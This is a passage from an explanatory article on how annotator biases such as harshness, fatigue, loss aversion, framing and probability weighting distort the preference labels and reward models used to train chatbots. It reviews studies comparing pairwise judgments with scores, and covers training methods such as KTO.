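| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
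| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparison had a lower error and took less time in all seven tasks. The largest gain was for distances, where the converted numbers were barely better than chance. Taglines and search results had no right answer, so "error" for those tasks means disagreement between people. A bias that everyone shared would lower that figure.

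These gains can't come from removing constant harshness. The researchers compared numbers given by the same person, so anyone who overestimated every distance by the same amount would still get the order right. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and then checking which score is higher. A direct comparison is a new judgment, and it can contain less random error than the scores. The data-processing inequality, a theorem that converting data into a simpler form can't add information, doesn't rule this out because it only covers comparisons calculated from the scores.

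A comparison still gives only one of two answers, whereas a score can take many values. A follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), proved that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate with either kind of data, apart from constant factors. Which is better therefore depends mainly on how noisy each judgment is, rather than on how many there are. The advice from 2014 was to run a small pilot with questions whose answers are known, and to use comparisons if their noise is low enough.

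### Lawyers comparing legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons on professional work, such as legal memos, which is much harder to judge than the area of a circle. It used 30 realistic tasks, such as explaining to a client what a company may not do between signing and closing a deal. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers set the level by asking for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance, so the intended order didn't depend on either way of judging.

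The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three outputs in pairs or scored each one with a rubric. A rubric is an expert-written checklist that awards points for specific content and deducts points for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

The comparisons came much closer to the intended order than the rubric scores did. Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments for each task and calculated their rank correlation with that order, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes, and a typical rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

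The difference between the two methods was smaller for single judgments. The lawyers favoured the intended better output in 66.9% of comparisons and rated it higher in their rubric scores 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Pooling makes this gap look larger. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and if each comparison is right 67% of the time and errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 90% of the time.

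Harshness doesn't explain the rubrics' poor result either, because each lawyer scored all three outputs for a task. Part of the problem was that about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, even though the total scores were spread widely. Deductions contributed little, since removing them hardly changed the result for human judges.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of giving a number, because a rubric also breaks quality into parts. The lawyers might have recovered the order better with a single overall score from 1 to 7, or with a different checklist, but the study tested neither.

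A more serious problem is that the output meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. A moderate preference for length would have been enough to produce much of the result, although the lawyers didn't choose the longer output every time. If they had, they would have matched the intended order in far more than 66.9% of comparisons.

Yang and colleagues checked this by reversing the lengths. They kept each excellent output and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by the original difference in length. For example, if the excellent output had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 of these comparisons. They preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

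To estimate the role of length, the researchers assumed that length had helped the excellent output before as much as it hurt that output afterwards. The midpoint between the two results, 57.0%, is the estimated preference for the excellent output at equal length. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about 66%. The share left for everything else is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 6% to 57%. The extra words may also have contained useful analysis, in which case some of the lawyers' preference for longer outputs was justified.

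The 57.0% is only slightly above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the figures come from different sets of pairs and the rubrics were never tested with reversed lengths. Comparisons may have done well here partly because the lawyers responded to a cue that happened to match the intended order. The researchers also suggest the lawyers may have been quick partly because they used shortcuts such as favouring length.

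### What is lost without the numbers

Wang and Shah's rule for ordering two items scored by different raters, which gives more weight to larger gaps between the scores, always beats a coin flip. Any single rater would give the better item more points than the worse one, so the better item's leads under the two possible assignments of items to raters add up to a positive number. The better item therefore leads in both assignments, or leads in one by more than it trails in the other.

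Wang and Shah also prove that only a rule with some randomness can guarantee an advantage, because any fixed rule does no better than guessing on some scales. The advantage can be small, but a method that uses only order gets no information at all when each person sees just one item, as in many tests of website designs.

Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay data show how more information about the strength of preferences can distinguish large improvements from small ones. One of the highest values was for replacing an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message with a real explanation of data structures. One of the lowest was for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

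Whitfill and Slocum tested whether such amounts help to choose between whole models. They used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge them overall. A method trained on the amounts put more weight on a model that people liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, while a method trained on choices alone did so in 83%. When they trained a chatbot on the real data, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, in 51.6% and 51.1% of cases. When cases were weighted by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on choices did better on differences of style, with 66.7% compared with 55.6%.

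Ariely and colleagues used arbitrary digits to shift the prices people offered, so the amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collect may also be open to anchoring. Whitfill and Slocum ask how much an improvement from one answer to another is worth, so a constant added to the value of both answers cancels. They also divide each person's amounts by how much those amounts vary, which removes the effect of an anchor that triples everything one person offers. This division can't remove the effects of anchors that differ between questions. The amounts were also hypothetical.

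### Fatigue and mood

An annotator's state can change during a day of work, and ranking removes only some of the effects. A tired annotator who takes a point off every answer will still rank the answers in the same order, but one who starts paying less attention to accuracy and more to length may rank them differently.

The earlier example shows the difference. A is worth 6 and B is worth 5, but B is two units longer. If length has a pull of 0.4 per unit in the morning, A leads by 0.2, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the annotator will choose it 55% of the time. If the pull doubles to 0.8 by the evening, B leads by 0.6 and the annotator chooses A only 35% of the time. Tiredness could also just add random errors, which would move the choices towards 50% and make the gap in quality look smaller.

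*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the concern that annotators who work under strain or read distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This would be a change in what they value, so it would survive ranking. The paper contains no data from preference annotators, and most of the evidence it cites for psychological strain comes from content moderation.

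It calculates that if 20% of judgments come from annotators whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall rate of choosing that answer rises by 3 points. From an even split, this adds 0.12 to the comforting answer's lead in learned reward. Reinforcement learning can magnify this lead. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model (a strength of 0.1 in the paper's formula), the odds of producing the comforting answer instead of the other would more than triple in the ideal case.

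Hiring more annotators under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and it would add less precision than expected because their errors would be correlated. For example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

Researchers could test the effects of fatigue by having annotators rate some answers and compare others throughout a session, with the material in random order. If fatigue only makes people harsher, their ratings should fall over the session while their choices stay the same. If it changes what they pay attention to, their choices should also shift, for instance towards longer or more comforting answers.

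## Loss aversion and framing

Harshness and most anchors push all of a person's scores in the same direction, but loss aversion gives extra weight only to outcomes that fall below what the person treats as normal. It leaves the order correct when the items are sure outcomes that differ in a single quality, but it can reverse the order when they differ in several qualities or when one of them is a bet.

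### The value function

Prospect theory, the account of choice under risk that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point. Someone who expected a bonus of $1,000 and receives $800 may experience a loss of $200 despite being $800 richer. In the 1992 version of the theory, the felt value of an outcome *x*, counted from the reference point, is

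$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 1, gains and losses of the same size count equally, and above 1 losses count more. The exponent α is usually below 1, which makes the second hundred dollars matter less than the first, whether gained or lost. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With those estimates, the felt value of gaining $100 is 58 and that of losing $100 is −129.

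### How strong and how common loss aversion is

The well-known estimate of 2.25 for the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, came from 25 graduate students whose choices between lotteries did not affect their pay (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*). The final version of that paper, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites two narrower analyses with lower estimates. An analysis of 17 studies of financial lotteries estimated 1.31, and an analysis of 33 studies of consumer brand choice estimated 1.49 and 1.73.

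Many people may not be loss averse, even if the average is near 2. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,000 people in three representative US samples and found that about half were loss tolerant, meaning they weighted losses less than gains. One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, which loses a dollar on average. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, 60% took the bet, compared with 28% of students. Economists had predicted the student figure almost exactly but expected only 30% of the general population to accept.

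A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this, because only 39% of the same sample preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Chapman and colleagues suspect that earlier research found more loss aversion mainly because it relied on students. Some studies also never offered a bet that loses money on average, so they couldn't have detected people who like such bets.

Other critics doubt that loss aversion is a general principle. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins quotes the researcher David Gal, who argues that people don't rate the pain of losing $10 as more intense than the pleasure of gaining $10. Gal also found that over 80% of participants in one study would keep a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall.

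A person who is loss averse in one setting may not be in another. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, estimated loss aversion for the same participants from lottery choices and from how much tedious work they would do for certain or uncertain pay. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.09. Results from bets may therefore be a poor guide to how annotators judge text.

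### Sure outcomes on one dimension

On a single dimension, loss aversion is an increasing transformation, so an annotator who makes no random errors will still rank answers correctly. Suppose an annotator compares three answers only by their accuracy. One is a step better than the annotator expects (+1), one is as expected (0), and one is a step worse (−1). If losses count double and α is 1 for simplicity, the felt values are 1, 0 and −2, which leaves the order unchanged.

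The distortion returns when a reward model infers the size of the gaps between answers from how often people choose each one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the +1 answer over the 0 answer 73% of the time, and the 0 answer over the −1 answer 88% of the time. The reward model therefore learns gaps of 1 and 2, although the two steps in accuracy were equal.

Suppose a change to the chatbot would make half of its answers better than expected by 1.5 and the other half worse by 1. The average answer would improve by 0.25. But the reward model scores the improvements as +1.5 and the declines as −2, for an average of −0.25. Training will therefore select against the change, even though no annotator ever saw this bet or made a wrong choice.

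The learned reward rejects the change whenever λ is above 1.5, so the dispute over estimates matters. Training would reject the change at 1.96, the mean that Brown and colleagues report, but accept it at 1.31, the estimate from financial lotteries.

The distortion also depends on the mix of annotators. Suppose half of them count losses double and the other half count them at half weight. The first group chooses the 0 answer over the −1 answer 88% of the time and the second group 62%, for an overall rate of 75%. The learned gap is then 1.1, close to the true gap of 1. This is partly luck, because the two weights average 1.25. Still, the example shows that a loss-averse majority in student experiments doesn't guarantee a large distortion in pooled labels.

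Annotators are sometimes right to give bad answers extra weight. A wrong dose in medical advice can do far more harm than a slightly better explanation does good. This is a reason to weigh answers by their consequences, but loss aversion leads annotators to give extra weight to answers that are worse than they happened to expect.

### Several dimensions and a shifting reference point

Loss aversion can change which answer ranks higher when annotators judge answers on two dimensions. Suppose they score accuracy and clarity from 0 to 10 and care about both equally. Answer X is accurate but hard to read, at (8, 3), and answer Y is middling on both, at (5.5, 5). X has the higher total, 11 to 10.5.

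If the annotator is used to answers at (5, 5), X is a gain of 3 in accuracy and a loss of 2 in clarity, while Y is a gain of 0.5 in accuracy and no change in clarity. The table shows how much each answer is worth to annotators with different loss aversion and reference points.

| Reference point | Weight on losses | Value of X | Value of Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.5 | X |
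| (5, 5) | 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0.5 | Y |
| (3, 3) | 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 | X |

An annotator used to worse answers, at (3, 3), sees no losses in either answer, so loss aversion doesn't affect the choice and X wins again. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share choosing X would be 62% in the first row, 18% in the second and 62% in the third. The reversal requires only a λ above 1.25, and all the averages from the meta-analyses are higher than that.

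If annotators' expectations rise as chatbots improve, the same pair of answers could get different labels in different years. A reward model trained on both sets of labels would give the two answers similar scores, as if they were close in quality. But the disagreement wouldn't be noise in the usual sense, since annotators in each year would be judging consistently against a different reference point.

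*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment with the same structure. People imagined that a training job was ending and chose between two new ones. Job A offered limited contact with others and a 20-minute commute, and job D was moderately sociable but an hour away. When the old job was isolated but only 10 minutes away, 70% chose job A. When it was very sociable but 80 minutes away, 33% did. In the first version, both new jobs meant a longer commute, so people avoided the larger increase. In the second, both meant less company, so people kept as much company as they could. The majority preference reversed even though everyone made a pairwise comparison of the same two jobs.

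### Possessions and defaults

Ownership can have an even larger effect. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, offered students a choice between a coffee mug and a large chocolate bar. Of the 55 who started with neither, 56% chose the mug. Of the 76 who already had a mug, 89% kept it, and of the 87 who already had the chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug. Economists call this the endowment effect. The usual explanation is that giving up the item they already had counts as a loss, which outweighs the gain of getting the other.

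Prices follow a similar pattern. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, students who owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but only the owners had to give up a mug to get the cash.

People also favour an option because it is the current arrangement. In a survey of electricity customers in California, 60% of those with reliable service ranked their own service first among six combinations of price and reliability. Only 6% preferred the less reliable service that other customers had, although it would have cut their rates by 30%. Of those with the less reliable service, 58% ranked their own first and 6% chose the more reliable one at a 30% higher price. Some of this may reflect habit, because people who live with power cuts can learn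 to cope with them. But habit can't explain why an option in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's hypothetical investment problems became more popular when they described it as the existing investment.

In those problems, the existing option's advantage grew with the number of alternatives. If the same happens when annotators judge answers, labelling one answer as the chatbot's current reply could distort a choice among many answers more than a choice between two.

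Researchers dispute whether loss aversion explains the endowment effect. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, argue that experiments such as the one with mugs and chocolate have been misread. People may take the first item as a gift and feel reluctant to hand it back. When Plott and Zeiler used neutral language and a careful pricing procedure, the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs nearly disappeared. They also found that willingness to trade varied with how much the instructions emphasised gifts.

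Campos-Mercade and colleagues still found an endowment effect when they avoided telling people that they owned the item. They randomly placed one of two objects, such as a picnic mat or a thermos, in each participant's cubicle. If the starting object didn't matter, about half of the participants should have swapped, but only 38% did. The researchers estimated that about three-quarters of participants were loss averse and one-quarter were gain-seeking, giving more weight to gains than to losses.

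The experiment also tested where reference points come from. The researchers told some participants that there was a 50% chance they would have to swap whatever they chose. Agreeing to swap then guaranteed a swap, while trying to keep the object left the outcome uncertain. If expectations set the reference point, this should make loss-averse people more willing to swap and gain-seeking people less willing. The warning had no effect on average, but it increased swapping more among people who had seemed more loss averse when judging a different pair of objects earlier in the experiment. Expectations therefore seem to matter, although the effect changed direction at a λ of about 1.5 instead of the predicted 1. This suggests that an example of excellent work in annotators' instructions could raise the level from which they count losses.

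But annotators don't own the answers they compare, and choosing one doesn't mean giving up the other. One small experiment suggests that this could matter a lot. Loewenstein and Kahneman gave pens to half of a class of 63 students, asked everyone to rank six possible gifts by attractiveness, and then offered a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of the students who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. But the pen owners had not ranked pens as more attractive than the other students had. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that ownership mainly makes an item painful to give up. Judging which answer is better seems closer to ranking gifts by attractiveness, so the mug experiments probably overstate the effect on preference labels. The experiment with the two jobs is a better parallel, because both options were new.

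### Bets that mix gains and losses

Loss aversion can put two answers in the wrong order when the outcome of one is uncertain. Suppose a user's laptop is slow. One answer recommends leaving the system alone, and another suggests a command that is equally likely to improve the user's situation by 1.5 or make it worse by 1. The command is worth 0.25 on average, but an annotator who counts losses double values it at half of 1.5 minus half of 2, or −0.25, and prefers the first answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 44% of such annotators would choose the command, compared with 56% if they counted gains and losses equally.

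The numbers are the same as in the example with sure outcomes, but the error arises earlier because the annotator weighs the gain against the loss before choosing. Even a perfect record of the order would therefore contain the distortion. With sure outcomes, every comparison favoured the right answer on average, and the mistake appeared only when the reward model traded gains against losses.

Whether people prefer a bet or a sure amount can depend on how the choices are set up, because the setup can move their reference point. In *An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010), 136 students made series of such choices. Half compared a fixed bet with varying sure amounts, and the other half compared a fixed sure amount with a bet whose odds varied. The first group valued bets at close to their average payout, while students in the second group were three to four times as likely to avoid risk.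 Sprenger suggests that people take the fixed option as their reference point. If so, a bet looks dangerous when people expect a fixed sum, but loses much of its disadvantage when they expect the bet.

Developers often compare many new answers with one fixed answer from a reference model, as Bansal and colleagues did when they measured win rates. A cautious reference answer could make risky alternatives look worse than they would if they were compared with each other. The lottery experiment makes this plausible, but it didn't involve judging text.

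### Building the value function into training

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned prospect theory into a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer, and it trains the chatbot without a separate reward model.

For each answer, KTO calculates a reward *r*, the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot is to write that answer now than it was before training. If the answer has become twice as likely, *r* is 0.69. The reference point *z*₀ is an estimate of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point across its answers in general. The value of an answer is then

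$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the answer is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which replaces the original power function because the latter made training unstable. The parameter β controls how quickly the curve flattens. Training raises *v*, so it makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely relative to the reference point. A change that raises *r* for a good answer by changing the chatbot's behavior as a whole also raises *z*₀, so it does little to raise *v*. The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the loss-aversion coefficient and set the importance of desirable and undesirable answers.

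KTO matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score on the same problems by 4 points.

These results don't show that annotators are loss averse. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the shape of the value function from experiments with money and didn't measure how annotators weigh gains and losses. By default, KTO gives desirable and undesirable answers equal weight, which turns loss aversion off. Giving undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones lowered the GSM8K score to 47.0% and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, the researchers generally recommend giving desirable answers the same weight or up to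 50% more, though tasks such as preventing toxic output may need more weight on undesirable answers. The best weights depend on what the developers want from the chatbot, so they would be weak evidence about the people who labelled the data.

Another explanation for KTO's success has little to do with loss aversion. Because the logistic curve flattens at both ends, an answer whose reward is already extremely high or low has almost no influence on training. Some of these answers are mislabeled, so ignoring them can help, though KTO may also ignore difficult examples that the model needs.

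Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't affect comparisons between the answers, but can move some of them from below a fixed reference point to above it. We therefore can't tell from a ranking alone which answers people experience as losses. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can help locate the reference point, but they also bring back rater offsets.

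### Frames that match and frames that differ

Framing can move the reference point without changing any facts. Suppose two answers describe different treatments, one with a 90% survival rate and the other with 80%. The first treatment looks better whether both answers give survival rates or both give death rates (10% and 20%). When outcomes are certain and differ on one dimension, a frame that both items share doesn't change their order. It can still change how large the gap feels, since ten extra deaths may seem more serious than ten fewer survivors.

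The ranking is less reliable if the answers use different frames. Suppose one answer reports that 90 of 100 patients survive the first treatment, and the other reports that 8 of 100 die after the second. The second treatment saves two more people. But an annotator who counts survivors as gains and deaths as losses, with losses counting double, values the first at 90 and the second at −16. An annotator who did the subtraction would avoid this mistake, but for one in a hurry, the wording acts as a cue attached to one answer, so its effect survives ranking as a preference for length does.

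In telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver, 29% of people found it acceptable for a car dealer to respond to a shortage by charging $200 above the list price. When the dealer instead ended a $200 discount, 58% found it acceptable. Each group judged only one version. If someone ranked two answers that both called the increase a surcharge, the effect of the wording might cancel, but if only one did, it would probably count against that answer.

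### The disease problem

When risk is involved, changing the frame that all the options share can reverse their ranking. In a problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), an unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people, and there are two programs to fight it. One group of 152 people read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure program. A second group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure program.

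Both groups compared the same two programs, and within each group both programs had the same frame. Ranking did not remove the framing effect because the frame changed how people felt about risk, and only one of the programs involved risk.

The value function explains the reversal if people count lives saved as gains and deaths as losses. With α at 0.88, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 106. Saving 600 has a value of 278, so a one-third chance of it is worth 93, and the sure program wins. In the other frame, 400 certain deaths have a value of −195 before the weight for losses, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of −186, so the gamble wins. Multiplying both numbers by 2.25 doesn't change which is larger. Loss aversion in the strict sense therefore plays no part in this reversal, which comes from the moving reference point and the curve of the value function. (People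 may also misjudge the probabilities, a separate distortion.)

Both programs save 200 people on average, so neither choice is clearly wrong. But the same calculation can give a higher value to a program that saves fewer people on average. If the gamble had a 36% chance of saving everyone, it would save 216 people on average. With outcomes framed as lives saved, the sure program would still have the higher value, at 106 compared with 100 for the gamble. With outcomes framed as deaths, the gamble would have the higher value.

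The replication project that confirmed anchoring across 36 samples also repeated the disease problem and found the same effect at roughly half the original size. Part of the effect may come from people who read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", because the two versions are then not equivalent for them.

### Framing in annotation

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled preference for a frame to distort. Drawing on decades of survey research, they distinguish stable preferences from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations stand out, and from non-attitudes, which are responses from people who have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. For example, one annotator scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye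 a good role model?" as 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

A constructed preference can still be useful. If someone prefers answer A in three-quarters of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But if the context varies with something the chatbot shouldn't learn, such as wording, a ranking will clearly record a preference that the wording helped create.

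Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same annotators had rated, giving 673 observations from 100 people. They judged that three pairs were equivalent in meaning and that one prompt in each of the other four should have been rated more harmful. They classed 78 observations, or 11.6%, as strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the less harmful prompt was rated more than 15 points higher.

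In the most extreme case, an annotator gave a rating of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request that the researchers treat as equivalent.

These were ratings of single prompts, and few of the differences resembled the gain and loss frames of the disease problem. The analysis also can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. In PRISM, another dataset that the researchers examined, an annotator scored the same exchange of greetings as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, although the wording hadn't changed. If developers ranked the prompts by score, the 31 ratings in the wrong direction would produce wrong labels. Annotators might not make those mistakes if they compared the prompts directly, since Shah and colleagues found that people often compare two items more accurately than they score them.

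Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Dropping the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings in one direction rather than just adding noise. But the rating scale may explain part of the gap, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

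Gain and loss wording has a clearer effect on models' advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in areas such as health and finance, and asked seven language models whether to go ahead. They gave the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. In at least 92% of these changes, the loss wording made the advice more cautious, moving it from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". The models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases.

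Developers also use models as annotators, so this sensitivity could affect preference labels. But nearly all of the changes involved "uncertain", an option that a forced choice between two answers doesn't offer. Without that option, the models might choose consistently, or the wording might affect which answer they choose.

Zhang and colleagues also asked three people to rate 140 pairs of the models' replies without knowing which wording had produced them. The raters scored how risky each reply made the action seem on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 3.51 under the loss wording and 3.24 under the gain wording. Because the replies themselves differed, this result shows a change in the models' advice, not that the raters misjudged it.

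The wording of an answer can also influence people who know something about the subject. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) had 162 people who reported medical training or experience answer exam questions before and after reading a language model's analysis. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but an average of 2.8% of responses across the models changed from right to wrong. In one case, the question described a patient who had earwax but heard well, and the participant abandoned the correct answer after the model mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss. The participant's explanation fits loss aversion, but it also fits trust in the model, which was the most common pattern in participants' explanations. The study didn't test its human participants on different wordings of the same facts.

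None of these three studies directly tests whether framing changes which of two answers an annotator prefers. Such a test would keep the facts in both answers fixed and reword one or both. The disease problem gives good reason to expect reversals when the answers differ in risk, but the size of the effect on real preference labels is unknown.

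## Probability weighting

Probability weighting changes how much an outcome's chance counts, rather than how much the outcome itself counts, as loss aversion does. People often treat a 1% risk as if it were several times larger, and a 99% chance as if it were much further from certain. Many options still end up in the same order. But when one option has better odds and the other has higher stakes, an annotator can rank the worse one first, even when comparing them directly and making no random errors.

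### The weighting function

In 1998 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a formula that replaces each probability *p* with a weight:

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

If the exponent γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is less than 1, probabilities below about 37% get too much weight and those above it get too little. The table gives the weights for γ = 0.61.

| Probability | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 37% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
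|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.9% | 7.9% | 19% | 37% | 45% | 78% | 94% |

A probability's weight is how much it influences a choice, which can differ from how likely the person believes the outcome is. Someone may know that a risk is 1% and still let it influence them as much as an 8% risk should.

When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version of prospect theory applies the formula to the chance of getting at least a given amount. For example, a gamble might offer a 30% chance of £20, a 50% chance of £10 and a 20% chance of nothing. The 80% chance of at least £10 has a weight of 67%, and the 30% chance of £20 has a weight of 33%. The weight on the £10 prize is the difference, 34%. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome.

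### When weighting changes the order

Probability weighting can't change the order of sure outcomes, because certainty keeps a weight of 1. It also can't reverse the order of two chances of winning the same prize, because a higher probability always gets a higher weight.

The order also stays the same in a third case, when one option is at least as likely as the other to reach every level of quality. Suppose two medical chatbots both give excellent advice 60% of the time. The first gives harmful advice 1% of the time and the second 2%, and the rest of their advice is adequate. The first is as likely as the second to give excellent advice and more likely to give advice that is at least adequate, so it ranks higher whatever the exponent.

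The order can change when people have to trade odds against stakes. Suppose a system is worth 10 in 99% of cases and −50 in the other 1%, when it gives a dangerous answer. Its mean value is 9.4, so it should beat a system that is always worth 9. Now suppose an annotator has no loss aversion but weights probabilities with an exponent of 0.61. The first system is then worth

$$0.941 \times 10 - 0.079 \times 50 \approx 5.5$$

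and loses the comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 60% of annotators would choose it if they went by the mean, but only 3% would if they weighted the odds this way.

The exact figure depends on the weighting function. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the 0.61 for gains, and 0.69 for losses, using a different function. Theirs values the system at about 7.1, still well below 9.

### Pricing a gamble or choosing it

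Probability weighting became popular partly because it explains the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People seem to seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and to avoid it when they have a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss. With the weights above, a 10% chance of $20 feels like $3.79 instead of its average payout of $2, while an 80% chance feels like $13.40 instead of $16. The same weights apply to losses, so people would pay too much to avoid a small risk and too little to avoid a large one.

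Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, tested whether this pattern depends on how people are asked. Each of the six gambles carried a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of either winning or losing $20. In one task, participants stated the most they would pay to play a gamble, or to avoid it if they could only lose money. In the other, they chose between each gamble and its average payout, such as a 10% chance of winning $20 or a sure $2.

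The fourfold pattern appeared in participants' prices but not in their choices, which fit the pattern no better than random choices would have. This difference between the tasks appeared both within the same people and between groups, and it remained after participants had a chance to review and change their answers.

A price is much like a rating in dollars, so here direct comparison removed a distortion in the prices. This may be because gambles are hard to price. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) had 252 people value pairs of gambles with equal average payouts. One pair was a 20% chance of $3 and a 2% chance of $30. When people named the prize that, at a 20% chance, would be as good as each gamble, they valued the 2% gamble more on average. When they instead named the chance of winning $30 that would be as good, they valued the 2% gamble less. Both results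 reversed for gambles with prizes of similar size, such as a 20% chance of $27 and an 18% chance of $30.

No fixed weighting function can produce opposite orders for the same two gambles. Shubatt and Yang suggest that people are unsure which prices match a gamble, and that their answers shift into the range of prices that are hard to compare with it. That range depends on the units of the price. When people price a small chance of a prize in sure money, the shift raises their answers, which looks like overweighting. They also cite evidence that the fourfold pattern is weaker in direct choices than in prices. This agrees with Harbaugh and colleagues on the direction of the difference, but it doesn't show that the pattern disappears in choices.

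### The common ratio effect

A second pattern appears strongly in pairwise comparisons. In a problem Kahneman and Tversky made famous in 1979, people choose first between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 80% of the original participants took the sure $3,000 in the first choice, but 65% took the riskier option in the second.

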